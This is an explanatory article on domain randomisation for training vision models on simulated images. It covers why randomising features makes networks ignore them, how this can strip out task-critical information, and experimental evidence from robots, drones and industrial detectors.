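# Domain randomisation for training vision models: its benefits and the risk of removing task-critical information

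## What is domain randomisation?

Domain randomisation is a method for training computer-vision models on simulated images. Developers build scenes in a simulator and randomly change the lighting, surface textures, camera and arrangement of objects from one training image to the next. This is meant to teach the model to ignore details that don't matter to its task, such as the colour of the lamps, and to find objects wherever they lie. The model should then also work on real images, which look different again. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced the visual form of the method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Their detector, trained only on rendered images, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, still count randomisation among the three main routes from simulation to working robots.

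Domain randomisation can teach a model to ignore the features varied in training, even when the task depends on them. A model that has learned to ignore colour may cope well with unusual yellow lighting but struggle to tell a red traffic light from a green one.

### Why train on simulated images?

A vision model learns from labelled examples, each an image paired with the right answer. Somebody usually has to label a real photograph, but a simulator can label its own images because a program generates the scene. Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026) describe the procedure in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*. The program samples values for geometry, materials and lighting, and a renderer turns them into a picture. Since the program holds every value, it can also output each object's outline, distance from the camera, and exact position and orientation. People cannot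 produce some of these labels by hand. One of the article's examples is a strawberry-picking robot that needs the fruit's orientation in three dimensions, which no annotator can read off a photograph with metric precision.

Simulated images are also quick to produce. *FalconApp* (2026), a system that trains object detectors for phones, renders and labels an image in about 0.2 seconds on one graphics card, or about 18,000 an hour. Real data can take much longer to collect. He and Xu cite a robot-learning project that needed 17 months and 13 robots to record roughly 130,000 demonstrations, though each demonstration is much more than one image.

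Simulation can also provide examples of events that are rare or dangerous to record. Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2026), in *ARCANE-PedSynth*, study how to predict whether a pedestrian will step in front of a car. In the standard real datasets, people are crossing in fewer than 10% of frames. Sudden dashes are even rarer, and researchers cannot ethically stage them. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, a survey of one widely used simulator, give indoor fires as another example. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, simulates a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

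Simulators do not automatically produce rare events, though. CARLA, the driving simulator that Riaz and colleagues used, treats roads as obstacles when it plans a pedestrian's path, so only 9% of its pedestrians cross the road. The team had to write its own control system to raise the rate to as much as 75%. Somebody has to decide what a simulated world contains, including everything that domain randomisation varies.

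### The reality gap

Models trained on simulated images often fail on real ones. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one on demonstrations from an unvaried simulator. On a real robot, it succeeded in 0% to 26% of trials, depending on the task.

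Researchers call the underlying mismatch the reality gap: the differences between simulated and real images that make a simulator-trained model fail on real ones. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list what simulated cameras tend to leave out. Fast renderers assume an ideal pinhole camera and omit lens flare, colour fringing at edges and the skew that a rolling shutter gives to moving objects. Many simulators add plain random noise of fixed strength, whereas the noise in a real sensor depends on temperature, motion, lighting and the surface in view. Generic materials lack the fine texture and reflectance of real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues write the visual part of the gap as

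$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

For each real situation *s*, the formula uses some measure *D* to score the difference between the images that the simulated and real cameras would produce, then averages the scores over situations.

They distinguish this from the *performance* gap, the difference between how well a model does in simulation and in reality. A team can shrink the performance gap without making the images more realistic if the model is robust to the difference between simulated and real images, and domain randomisation relies on this.

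The result from Jin and colleagues also suggests that unrealistic images are only part of the problem. When they tested the same models in the simulator with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, camera positions and objects, success rates were still only 11% to 36%. Models trained on one unvaried scene performed poorly in almost any other scene, simulated or real.

### The training objective

Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for the settings of one simulated scene: where the lamps are, what covers the table, where the camera stands. Ordinary simulator training fixes ξ. In domain randomisation the designer specifies a probability distribution *p*(ξ) instead, the program draws fresh settings from it and renders an image *x* from each draw, and training minimises the average error. In the notation of Jin and colleagues:

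$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\xi)}\;\ell\big(f_\phi(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the model, φ its adjustable weights, *y* the right answer and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from *y*. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018) makes explicit that the simulator is a function that returns the image and its label together, from a single draw. In the simplest version, the distribution is uniform, so every value between two limits is equally likely.

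Because the objective is an average, settings that are rare under *p*(ξ) have little influence on the trained model. He and Xu describe variants that train on the worst cases instead. This makes sense when failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

Tobin and colleagues hoped that, given enough variety in simulation, the real world would look to the model like one more variation, so the model would work there too. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) expresses this idea mathematically. It assumes that some setting ξ describes the real world and requires *p*(ξ) to give that setting a probability above zero. Jin and colleagues state the condition in terms of images, saying that the randomised simulator should be able to produce every image the real camera might take.

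Taken literally, either condition is hard to meet. If a renderer cannot draw lens flare, no choice of ξ will produce it. Sinha and colleagues point out more generally that rendering reproduces only the variation somebody has explicitly modelled. Even a probability above zero may be so small that nothing like the real scene appears in training. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue for a weaker requirement, that the variations need not look realistic as long as they are along dimensions that also vary in the real world. On that view, a wallpaper found in no real building is still useful because real walls differ from one another. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) deliberately used unrealistic settings to force a car detector to learn the essential features of a car.

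### What developers vary

The list of randomised properties has changed little since 2017, but the ranges and materials have changed more, as two recipes for table-top robot tasks show.

| Property | Tobin and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | Random colours, gradients and checker patterns on every surface, robot included | Walls and table, from a library of 11,000 surface images |
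| Lights | Number, position, direction, highlights | Colour, type, intensity, position |
| Camera | Anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box; small changes of angle and field of view | Shifted by up to 1 cm |
| Distractors (irrelevant objects) | 0 to 10 simple geometric shapes | Drawn from 731 objects in 147 categories |
| Placement | Objects anywhere on a table of fixed height | Table height changes by up to 3 cm |
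| Image noise | Type and amount | Not on the list |

Other current systems differ mainly in how plausible their scenes are. *AffordSim* (2026), which generates data for robot manipulation, varies background, lighting, object texture, object position and image noise. Its backgrounds can be random textures or a reconstruction, made from 10 to 20 photographs, of the room where the robot will work. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, gives each object a set of physically plausible finishes, such as ceramic or brushed metal.

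### The making of one training image

The 2017 method is the easiest to follow. The task is to locate a particular object, such as a cube, on a table from one webcam frame.

The program places the cube at a random spot on the table and chooses at random how many distractor objects to add. It might scatter four around the cube, such as a cone, a pyramid and two prisms. It then gives every surface a random texture, so the cube may have pink and green checks and the table may be orange. The camera starts roughly where the real webcam is, moves at random within a small box, points at a fixed place on the table, and then turns by up to 0.1 radians (about six degrees) in each direction. Its field of view widens or narrows by up to 5%. The program also randomises the number of lamps, their positions and how sharp their highlights are.

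MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose built-in renderer is not designed to be photorealistic, renders the scene as an image, and the program adds random noise. The program stores the image with a label, the three coordinates of the cube's centre. The network estimates these coordinates from the image at 224 by 224 pixels, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the label. The program then picks new random values for the next image. Tobin and colleagues repeated this hundreds of thousands of times.

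### Neighbouring methods

Data augmentation alters existing training images, for example by cropping them or shifting their colours, and usually keeps their labels. Mozifian and colleagues distinguish this from domain randomisation, which changes the scene before the image is rendered. Domain randomisation can therefore move a lamp and recompute the shadows, which a filter applied to a finished image cannot do. Many teams use both methods. *Learning to Predict Contact Force Distributions from Vision Leveraging Object Geometry Priors* (2026) randomises three lamps, the camera and the colour of each object in the simulator, then perturbs the brightness, contrast and hue of the rendered images.

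Domain adaptation aligns simulated and real data, using real images from the place where the model will be used. Jin and colleagues leave it out of their study because they test zero-shot transfer, in which a model goes from simulator to reality without training on real data for the task.

Photorealistic rendering instead tries to close the gap by making simulated images more like real ones. Its advocates find randomised scenes crude. For example, *RoboRender* (2026), which generates realistic video from simulated scenes, calls them "visually incoherent".

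The boundary between domain randomisation and augmentation blurs when developers apply random changes to real photographs over a wide range. The term domain randomisation can also cover this case, because some property still varies at random while the correct answer stays the same. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way. Its system uses a video generator to redraw recorded robot demonstrations with different backgrounds, object colours or materials, without changing the robot's movements.

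Roboticists also randomise physical properties, such as mass, friction and motor delays, so that a controller can cope with a robot whose exact behaviour they do not know. This kind of randomisation concerns movement rather than appearance, and the evidence about vision is separate from it.

### Nuisance factors and task-critical structure

In the cube example, moving the camera changes nearly every pixel but not the right answer, because the label gives the cube's position in the room, not in the picture. The camera's position and the cube's colour are nuisance factors, properties of the image that vary without affecting the right answer. The cube's place on the table is task-critical structure, a property that the right answer depends on.

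The program also randomises the cube's position. This does no harm because the position and the label come from the same draw, so they change together. Randomisation causes problems when it changes a task-critical property but not the label. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must reach for a red goal. If an image filter changes the goal's colour, the image no longer matches the reward. Kim and colleagues guard against a similar mismatch by having their system rewrite the robot's written instruction when it edits an attribute of the scene.

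Whether a visual property can be safely randomised depends on the task. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture, so their detector could use only size and shape. This suited their task because colour was irrelevant to it. The same method could not have trained a detector to pick out a red cube from two others that differ only in colour.

The designer has to decide, before training starts, which properties are nuisance factors and which are task-critical. This decision may take only a line of code. *Generating a Synthetic Dataset Using a Replicator*, an NVIDIA tutorial on training a detector for pallet jacks, sets the limits for position, rotation and scale as pairs of numbers. In *InstructMove*, each task has a configuration file that lists the factors to randomise.

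There is still little guidance on how to choose the randomisation distributions. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, noted that earlier work had tuned them by hand and that the best way to choose them was unclear. Adaptive methods, which adjust the distribution during training, reduce some of this manual work. But *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, points out that they need costly data from the real robot and a starting distribution that someone must still choose. He and Xu, writing in November 2026, report that the ranges are still set largely empirically. Language models can now propose ranges, but their survey leaves open whether to trust these proposals in safety-critical settings. Mozifian and colleagues offer a rule drawn from causal inference, that a variation is safe if it doesn't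 change the task's rewards or dynamics. The rule is sound, but the designer may not know which variations meet it.

Some settings also change both what a model should ignore and what it needs for the task. A random shift in hue imitates a coloured lamp, which a robot should ignore, but it also turns a red ball blue, which matters if the instruction was to pick up the red one. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) applied such shifts to a robot's camera images to protect it against coloured spotlights, and found that the trained model largely ignored colour.

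## How does randomising a feature teach a network to ignore it?

A network learns to ignore a randomised feature because using that feature does not lower its average error, while using other features does. The training objective has no explicit term for ignoring features.

### The information argument

Call the randomised feature *N*, the label *Y* and everything else in the image *R*. If the program draws *N* independently of the other two, then

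$$p(y\mid r,n)=\frac{p(y,r)\,p(n)}{p(r)\,p(n)}=p(y\mid r).$$

Knowing *N* does not change the probability of any answer, so the best predictor that uses *N* does no better than the best predictor without it.

Mutual information measures how much a feature *F* reveals about the label:

$$I(F;Y)=\sum_{f,y}p(f,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,y)}{p(f)\,p(y)}.$$

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. When *F* and *Y* are independent, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0 and the feature carries 0 bits. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives the right answer less probability. The lowest average loss a network can reach using *F* alone is *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*F*;*Y*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, so a feature that carries 0 bits cannot bring the loss below *H*(*Y*).

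Training approaches this optimum through many small adjustments. Suppose one weight in a network raises the score for "stop" whenever a lamp is red. If hue is random, red lamps appear with "go" as often as with "stop", and the adjustments to that weight from different images cancel on average. This takes many draws, because with only a handful of hues, some would appear mostly with one answer by chance, and the network could learn that association.

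### A signal with two lamps

In an invented example, a network must tell whether a signal means stop or go, and the two are equally common. The signal has two lamps, one above the other, and only one is lit at a time. Red always means stop and green always means go. The upper lamp usually means stop, but a few signals hang upside down, so position matches the label in 95% of the training images. The background matches the label in 90%, because most "stop" images come from towns and most "go" images from open country.

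A binary feature that agrees with the label in a fraction *a* of these images carries 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits of information about the label. The table shows the effect when the developer randomises first the background and then the lamp's hue, without changing the labels.

| | Nothing randomised | Background randomised | Background and hue randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
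| Information in lamp position | 0.71 bit | 0.71 bit | 0.71 bit |
| Information in background | 0.53 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Best accuracy on training images | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy of that predictor on single-lamp signals | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Randomising the background removes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. The network can still use colour, so it loses nothing it needs. The developer then randomises hue, perhaps to prepare the network for coloured street lighting, which leaves the position of the lit lamp as the only informative feature. The network learns to rely on position and classifies 95% of its training images correctly. On traffic signals with a single lamp that changes colour, the lit lamp is always in the same place, so the network is right half the time.

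In both steps, the program drew new values for a feature that had predicted the label and kept the label the same, so the feature no longer predicted it. The procedure does not distinguish a misleading feature from the one that defines the answer. The fall in training accuracy from 100% to 95% is an imperfect warning that the defining feature has been removed, because removing a real shortcut often lowers training accuracy too.

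### Randomisation as an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, put the argument in causal terms. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows stand in pastures and camels in deserts, because the country where someone took the picture influences both the animal and the landscape. Moving a cow to a desert would break the link. Randomly changing the landscape's colours can imitate that intervention, provided that

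$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\,h_y\big).$$

Here *f* is the process that produces the image, *h*<sub>d</sub> represents the features that come from the surroundings, and *h*<sub>y</sub> represents those that come from the label. Altering the finished photograph must give the same result as changing the surroundings before taking it and leaving the animal untouched. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly describes augmentation as an intervention on an image's style but not its content.

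Randomising the signal's hue breaks the condition, because the label determines the lamp's colour. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot check which kind of feature they have altered. They argue that augmentation may still help overall if weakening misleading features helps the model more than damaging useful ones harms it. Their method for choosing an augmentation trains a classifier to guess which domain an image came from, then selects the alteration that makes the classifier least accurate. The classifier's accuracy measures only how much information about the domain is lost, so the method could still select an alteration that also destroys information about the label.

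### Which features a network learns first

The information argument describes the best possible predictor, but a real network may rely on a feature because it is easy to learn. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, study how features compete during training. A network trained to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead, because grass appears in most cow pictures and strongly influences the early weight updates. The network can then memorise the few pictures of cows without grass. Blurring the images makes the fine texture of grass harder to detect, so the network learns more from the features of the cow.

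In one of their experiments, Shen and colleagues moved a misleading feature by up to two pixels at random on each pass through the data. Test performance improved significantly, although no other pixels changed. The network could still use the feature, but the feature was harder to learn. Randomisation can therefore change what a network relies on without removing all the information a feature carries. By the same reasoning, a moderate hue shift that left red and green distinguishable could still lead the signal network to rely on lamp position, if position were easier to learn than colour.

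Training on varied images also does not guarantee complete invariance. Shen and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models trained on heavily shifted and rescaled images could still be sensitive to a one-pixel shift when the inputs were far from the training data.

### When the label follows the change

A network trained on the same images can learn to track a property or to ignore it, depending on the labels. The detector of Tobin and colleagues learned to track position because its labels were coordinates. If the labels had been object types, such as "cube" or "cone", moving an object would not have changed its label, so position would have carried no information about the label.

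The signal example can be fixed in a similar way. The program can choose red or green at random, light either lamp at random and then set the label to match the colour. Colour then provides 1 bit of information about the label and position provides none, so a network trained on these images should also work on single-lamp signals. The original mistake was to change the hue but keep the old label. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a similar method for text, in which people edit a document just enough to change its correct label and the edited version becomes a new training example.

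A fixed rule about labels cannot always separate nuisance information from useful information. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), which studies robots that learn from demonstrations, points out that the distinction depends on the robot's current state as well as its task. A kettle's indicator light, for example, might matter only when the robot is about to pour.

### Discarding colour or correcting for the light

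A network can also handle varied lighting by estimating the colour of the light and correcting for it. A white card under yellow light and a yellow card under white light may look identical to a camera. The network can use the rest of the scene to distinguish them, because the same light falls on the walls and the table.

The information argument holds only if the randomised feature is independent of everything else in the image, as well as of the label. If the program tints the whole scene, an object's apparent colour becomes a poor guide by itself but remains informative when compared with its surroundings. Recolouring each object separately makes that comparison uninformative, because the surroundings no longer indicate how the object's colour was changed.

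In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) trained networks to make this correction. They rendered objects floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. Each object had one of 1,600 standard surface colours, and the network had to name that colour. One set of networks was trained with light that varied across 279 natural spectra, and another with only standard daylight. The correct label was always the surface colour, regardless of how the light changed its appearance.

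Under four new lights, the networks trained under varied light had a median accuracy of 80% across the colours tested, compared with 0% for those trained under fixed daylight. Removing the coloured patches reduced the first group's median to 40%. It fell to 0% when the researchers cut out the object and placed it in a room lit by a different light, or showed it with no background. These networks had evidently been using the surroundings to judge the light. Tests on successive layers showed that the correction for the light built up gradually through the network.

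The correction also worked better for the colours of light that varied most in training. Like natural daylight, the training lights varied mainly between yellow and blue. On an index where 1 means full correction, the networks averaged 0.96 under a yellowish light and 0.82 under a reddish one.

Developers can instead correct the image before the network receives it. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, studied errors in white balance, the camera's adjustment for the colour of the light. Simulated errors lowered the accuracy of six standard image classifiers by 10 to 11 percentage points. They tested two remedies separately, correcting the images first and training on realistic colour casts, and report improvements on three datasets. They criticise ordinary random colour changes for producing things that cameras rarely record, such as green skin and purple grass.

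Whether a network trained under varied lighting learns to correct colours for the lighting or to ignore colour depends partly on how much the task requires colour. In the experiment by Flachot and colleagues, the object's shape and position were random and only its surface colour gave the answer, so a network that ignored colour would have failed in training. A robot that can usually find the right object by its shape or place has less need to learn the correction and may largely ignore colour, as the model of Watanabe and colleagues did.

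### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on making a network ignore a feature. The experiment used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To see what the networks relied on, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

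The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from about 79,000, but kept its label. A cat's surface pattern now took on the style of a random painting, so it no longer predicted "cat", while the cat's outline mostly survived. After ResNet-50 was trained on these images, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time.

Tests on a second network confirmed that the texture information had gone. This network could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's overall shape. Its top five guesses included the right class 70% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on repainted images.

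Training on repainted images made ResNet-50 more robust to most kinds of distortion, including types it had never seen, though not to blur. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Some of that loss may have come from the difference between paintings and photographs, but texture also helps to identify many real objects. Geirhos and colleagues largely avoided the loss by mixing repainted and ordinary images, which kept texture useful in half of the training set. Further training on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's.

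Later work has overturned part of this account. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflicting images favoured texture by spreading it across the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the researchers cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%.

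Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, while those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Randomising a feature that is a minor cue in everyday photographs could therefore remove a major cue in other fields.

Another weakness of the original shape score is that it is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at using texture but no better at using shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The paper introduces a new test with separate, clearly recognisable shape and texture images. Training methods meant to favour shape increased the preference for shape on this test, but across networks of the same design, higher accuracy went with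 greater sensitivity to both cues. The mechanism that Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated therefore still holds, but their finding gives no general reason to train a network to ignore texture.

### What changes inside the network

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) examined networks that learned by trial and error to reach a red ball with a simulated robot arm. In half of the training set-ups, the colours and textures of the robot, floor, table and background changed at every step, but the ball stayed red.

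The researchers generated images that most strongly activated each filter in the networks. Without randomisation, the filters were simple and colourful. With randomisation, first-layer filters responded more to edges, but second-layer filters still resembled a red ball against blue-green, so the networks had retained red, the one colour that remained informative.

Dai and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity across test conditions, such as added noise or a moved camera. The activity overlapped more in networks trained with randomisation, which suggests that they processed the different scenes in more similar ways. Their behaviour was also more consistent, at least when objects changed. One arm, which also received readings from its joints, reached the ball in over 99% of trials whether or not its training was randomised. Adding a red cube to the scene reduced success to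 26% without randomised training, compared with 97% when training was randomised.

The tolerance did not extend to lighting, which training had never varied. In dim light, the same arm trained on randomised scenes succeeded in 44% of trials. Another arm, which had no joint readings, performed almost perfectly on randomised scenes but reached the ball in only 65% of trials with the simulator's original plain colours. It had adapted to randomised images, so the supposedly easier scene was unfamiliar.

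A network that behaves consistently as a feature varies can still represent that feature internally. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained on a set of dark backgrounds and a set of light ones, whose internal representations of the two sets formed separate clusters. A second agent, trained with an added regularisation term, represented both sets similarly. The lack of intermediate backgrounds in training may have encouraged the separation, but the result shows that randomisation alone does not always erase a feature from a network's internal activity.

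For a robot in use, a feature matters only if it affects the robot's movements. *It's Not Just More Demos* measures this effect directly by changing an image in ways that leave the task the same and recording how much the trained robot's predicted actions change.

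## How well do models trained on randomised images work in the real world?

Models trained only on randomised images can work well enough in the real world to guide a robot's grasp or find parts in a factory. But in recent tests on warehouse pallets and scratched surfaces, they did worse than models trained on real images, and models trained on both kinds of image generally did best.

### Finding objects on a table

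Tobin and colleagues tested their method on eight simple shapes, including a cone, a cube and several prisms. They trained a detector for each shape in simulation, then took 60 webcam photographs of each real object on a table, 480 in all. The object stood alone in 20 photographs, among distractors in another 20, and partly hidden behind a distractor in the rest. The camera stayed in one place, but the researchers did not control the lighting or clear away the cables in the background.

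On average, the detectors located the objects to within about 1.5 cm. The error ranged from 0.6 cm for a hexagonal prism among distractors to 3.2 cm for a partly hidden tetrahedron. The detectors were about as accurate as an older technique that used higher-resolution images. On simulated images, though, their error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomisation had only partly closed the reality gap.

The accuracy was good enough for grasping. The researchers used two of their most reliable detectors to guide a robot arm, testing each in 20 increasingly cluttered scenes. The arm picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, though with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Another detector, trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, guided the arm to the can in 9 of 10 attempts when the distractors were other groceries.

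Ablation experiments, which each remove one component, tested which parts of the method mattered. The table gives the average error in centimetres on real photographs after training on 20,000 simulated images.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

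A detector trained without distractors never had to tell the target from other objects during training. It did almost as well as the full method when the target was alone, but its error rose to 7.2 cm when other objects were present.

Accuracy also fell sharply when the program used fewer than 1,000 different textures, even with the number of training images held at 10,000. The program reduced the number of lighting conditions at the same time, so the experiment does not separate the effects of texture and lighting.

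With enough simulated images, a detector that started from random weights did nearly as well as one that started from a network already trained on real photographs. The researchers had expected this pre-training to be necessary, but it helped mainly when simulated images were few. As a result, the best detectors were often trained without any real images.

The detectors trained on randomly coloured targets could find an object even when its neighbours were the same colour. But the task never depended on colour, so the experiment could not have revealed any harm from ignoring it.

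### Flying a drone indoors

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) flew a real drone with a network trained entirely in virtual corridors. The simulator varied the wall textures, lighting and furniture, and the network used single camera images to choose a direction that avoided obstacles. In one building, the drone flew 164 metres with 6 collisions, and in a narrower one, it flew 55 metres with 4. A simpler controller had 13 and 7 collisions over similar distances. But that controller had also learned in the randomised simulator, so the flights do not show what randomisation contributed.

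In one test, networks had to mark which parts of 620 real images were free of nearby obstacles. A network trained in virtual corridors with random textures and lighting did better than one trained in the same corridors with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of a corridor from one of the test buildings. The second comparison is weaker evidence for the benefit of randomisation, because the randomised network trained on nine corridors and the other network trained on one.

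During one flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it. The randomised training scenes had contained no such door.

### A humanoid robot that opens doors

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a much harder task, training a humanoid robot in simulation to walk up to a door, open it and go through. The robot had a colour camera and sensors in its joints, but no depth measurements. It faced three kinds of door: a push door with a lever handle, a pull door with a lever handle, and a door with a push bar.

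Training had three stages. A first controller learned by trial and error, with access to information that a real robot lacks, such as the exact position of the door handle. A second controller learned to imitate the first from camera images. The second controller then practised by itself, with a reward mainly for getting through the door. This stage allowed it to learn behaviour the first controller had never needed, such as keeping the handle in view.

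The simulator varied the doors' physical properties, such as size, weight and hinge resistance. It also gave each surface a new material about once a second and lit the scene with more than 5,000 panoramic images of different places and times of day. The researchers trained six versions of the controller to measure what the visual variety contributed. Each success rate in the table comes from 120 trials on unfamiliar doors.

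| Surfaces in training | Lighting | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | Fixed | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Random solid colours | Varied | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 10% of the materials | Fixed | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of the materials | Varied | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All materials | Fixed | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All materials | Varied | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

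Visual randomisation raised success rates from 5–20% to 81–86%. Random solid colours under varied lighting, which Xue and colleagues compare to Tobin and colleagues' set-up, achieved 66–70%, so most of the gain did not require realistic materials. The full range of materials added another 15 to 18 percentage points. The table does not show how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

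These trials almost certainly took place in simulation, although Xue and colleagues do not say so outright. The best version succeeded in 80.8% to 85.8% of trials, exactly the range the controller reached at the end of its simulated training. The baseline was also easy to beat, because a controller that has seen only grey surfaces will probably struggle with any textured door. The experiment therefore does not show that randomisation beats a carefully built realistic scene.

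On real doors in places that were not used in training, the robot succeeded in 83% of trials. Experienced human operators controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset succeeded in 80%, and inexperienced ones in 60%. The robot was also 23% to 32% faster than the operators. It did better partly because remote control was awkward, and the operators often misjudged the force of the spring-loaded handle or how far the robot was leaning.

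The real trials show that the whole system works, but they compare it with people and not with a version trained on unvaried images, so they don't show how much visual randomisation contributes on a real door. As with the table-top shapes, the robot also had little need to use colour, since a lever works the same way whether it is brass or painted green.

### Comparisons with real training images

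Industrial inspection offers more direct comparisons, because researchers can train the same detector on simulated images, real images or both. They usually score it by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. In the common mAP@50 version, a detection counts if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

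Models trained only on simulated images can score highly on real ones. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) randomised lighting, materials and the placement of industrial parts within physically plausible limits. Their detectors scored 98.7% on real images in a public robotics test and 97.9% in an automotive one, though these tests had only 190 and 75 images. The detectors scored 95.1% on the team's own harder test, which had 32 kinds of object, many of them similar.

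In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) compared simulated and real images for training models to detect pallets in a warehouse. They had 160 real photographs and rendered three sets of 500 images. The first set resembled a real warehouse, the second mixed realistic and stylised elements, and the third was highly random, with surfaces of animal fur or artificial grass and wheelchairs in some scenes. All the detectors started from a network trained on ordinary photographs.

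On ordinary warehouse scenes, detectors trained only on rendered images did far worse than those trained on real ones. At best, they beat a detector trained on only 16 real photographs. Adding rendered images to those 16 photographs clearly improved the results, and adding them to larger sets of real photographs still helped, but less. Training on rendered images first and real ones afterwards usually worked better than mixing them from the start.

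The half-realistic rendered images helped the detector most on ordinary scenes, while the random ones helped most on unfamiliar scenes, where pallets had unusual colours or positions or were more hidden from view. Each test had only 20 photographs, and Bay and colleagues caution that some differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained detectors to find scratches on a glossy toy car. They rendered the car with computer-generated scratches and random surroundings, then tested the detectors on real photographs. Detectors trained only on renderings performed clearly worse than those trained on the full set of real photographs. With less than half of the real set, however, detectors trained on real photographs alone performed badly. Adding the renderings kept performance high with only a tenth of the real photographs,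 and combining them with half of the real photographs gave better results than using the full real set alone. The researchers saw the same trend with a matte industrial grip.

The mixture in this comparison also contained more images in total, so the result does not show that a rendered image is as useful for training as a real one. The comparison is still fair if the aim is to save on photography and labelling, since renderings are cheap. Extra synthetic images may also not help when there are already enough real ones. In another of their experiments, a detector trained on real photographs of scratched screens scored 0.995 out of 1, and adding images from a generative model lowered the score by 0.005.

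*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) gives less direct evidence for driving, because its synthetic scenes come from a generative model, not a randomised simulator. Adding 420 of these scenes to a real dataset raised average precision from 0.36 to 0.40 across ten kinds of object, including cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. When the detectors with and without synthetic scenes were both trained for twice as long, the gain shrank to about 0.01. Training longer on the real data alone raised average precision to 0.42, more than adding the synthetic scenes did. Stopping training early can therefore make synthetic images look more valuable than they are.

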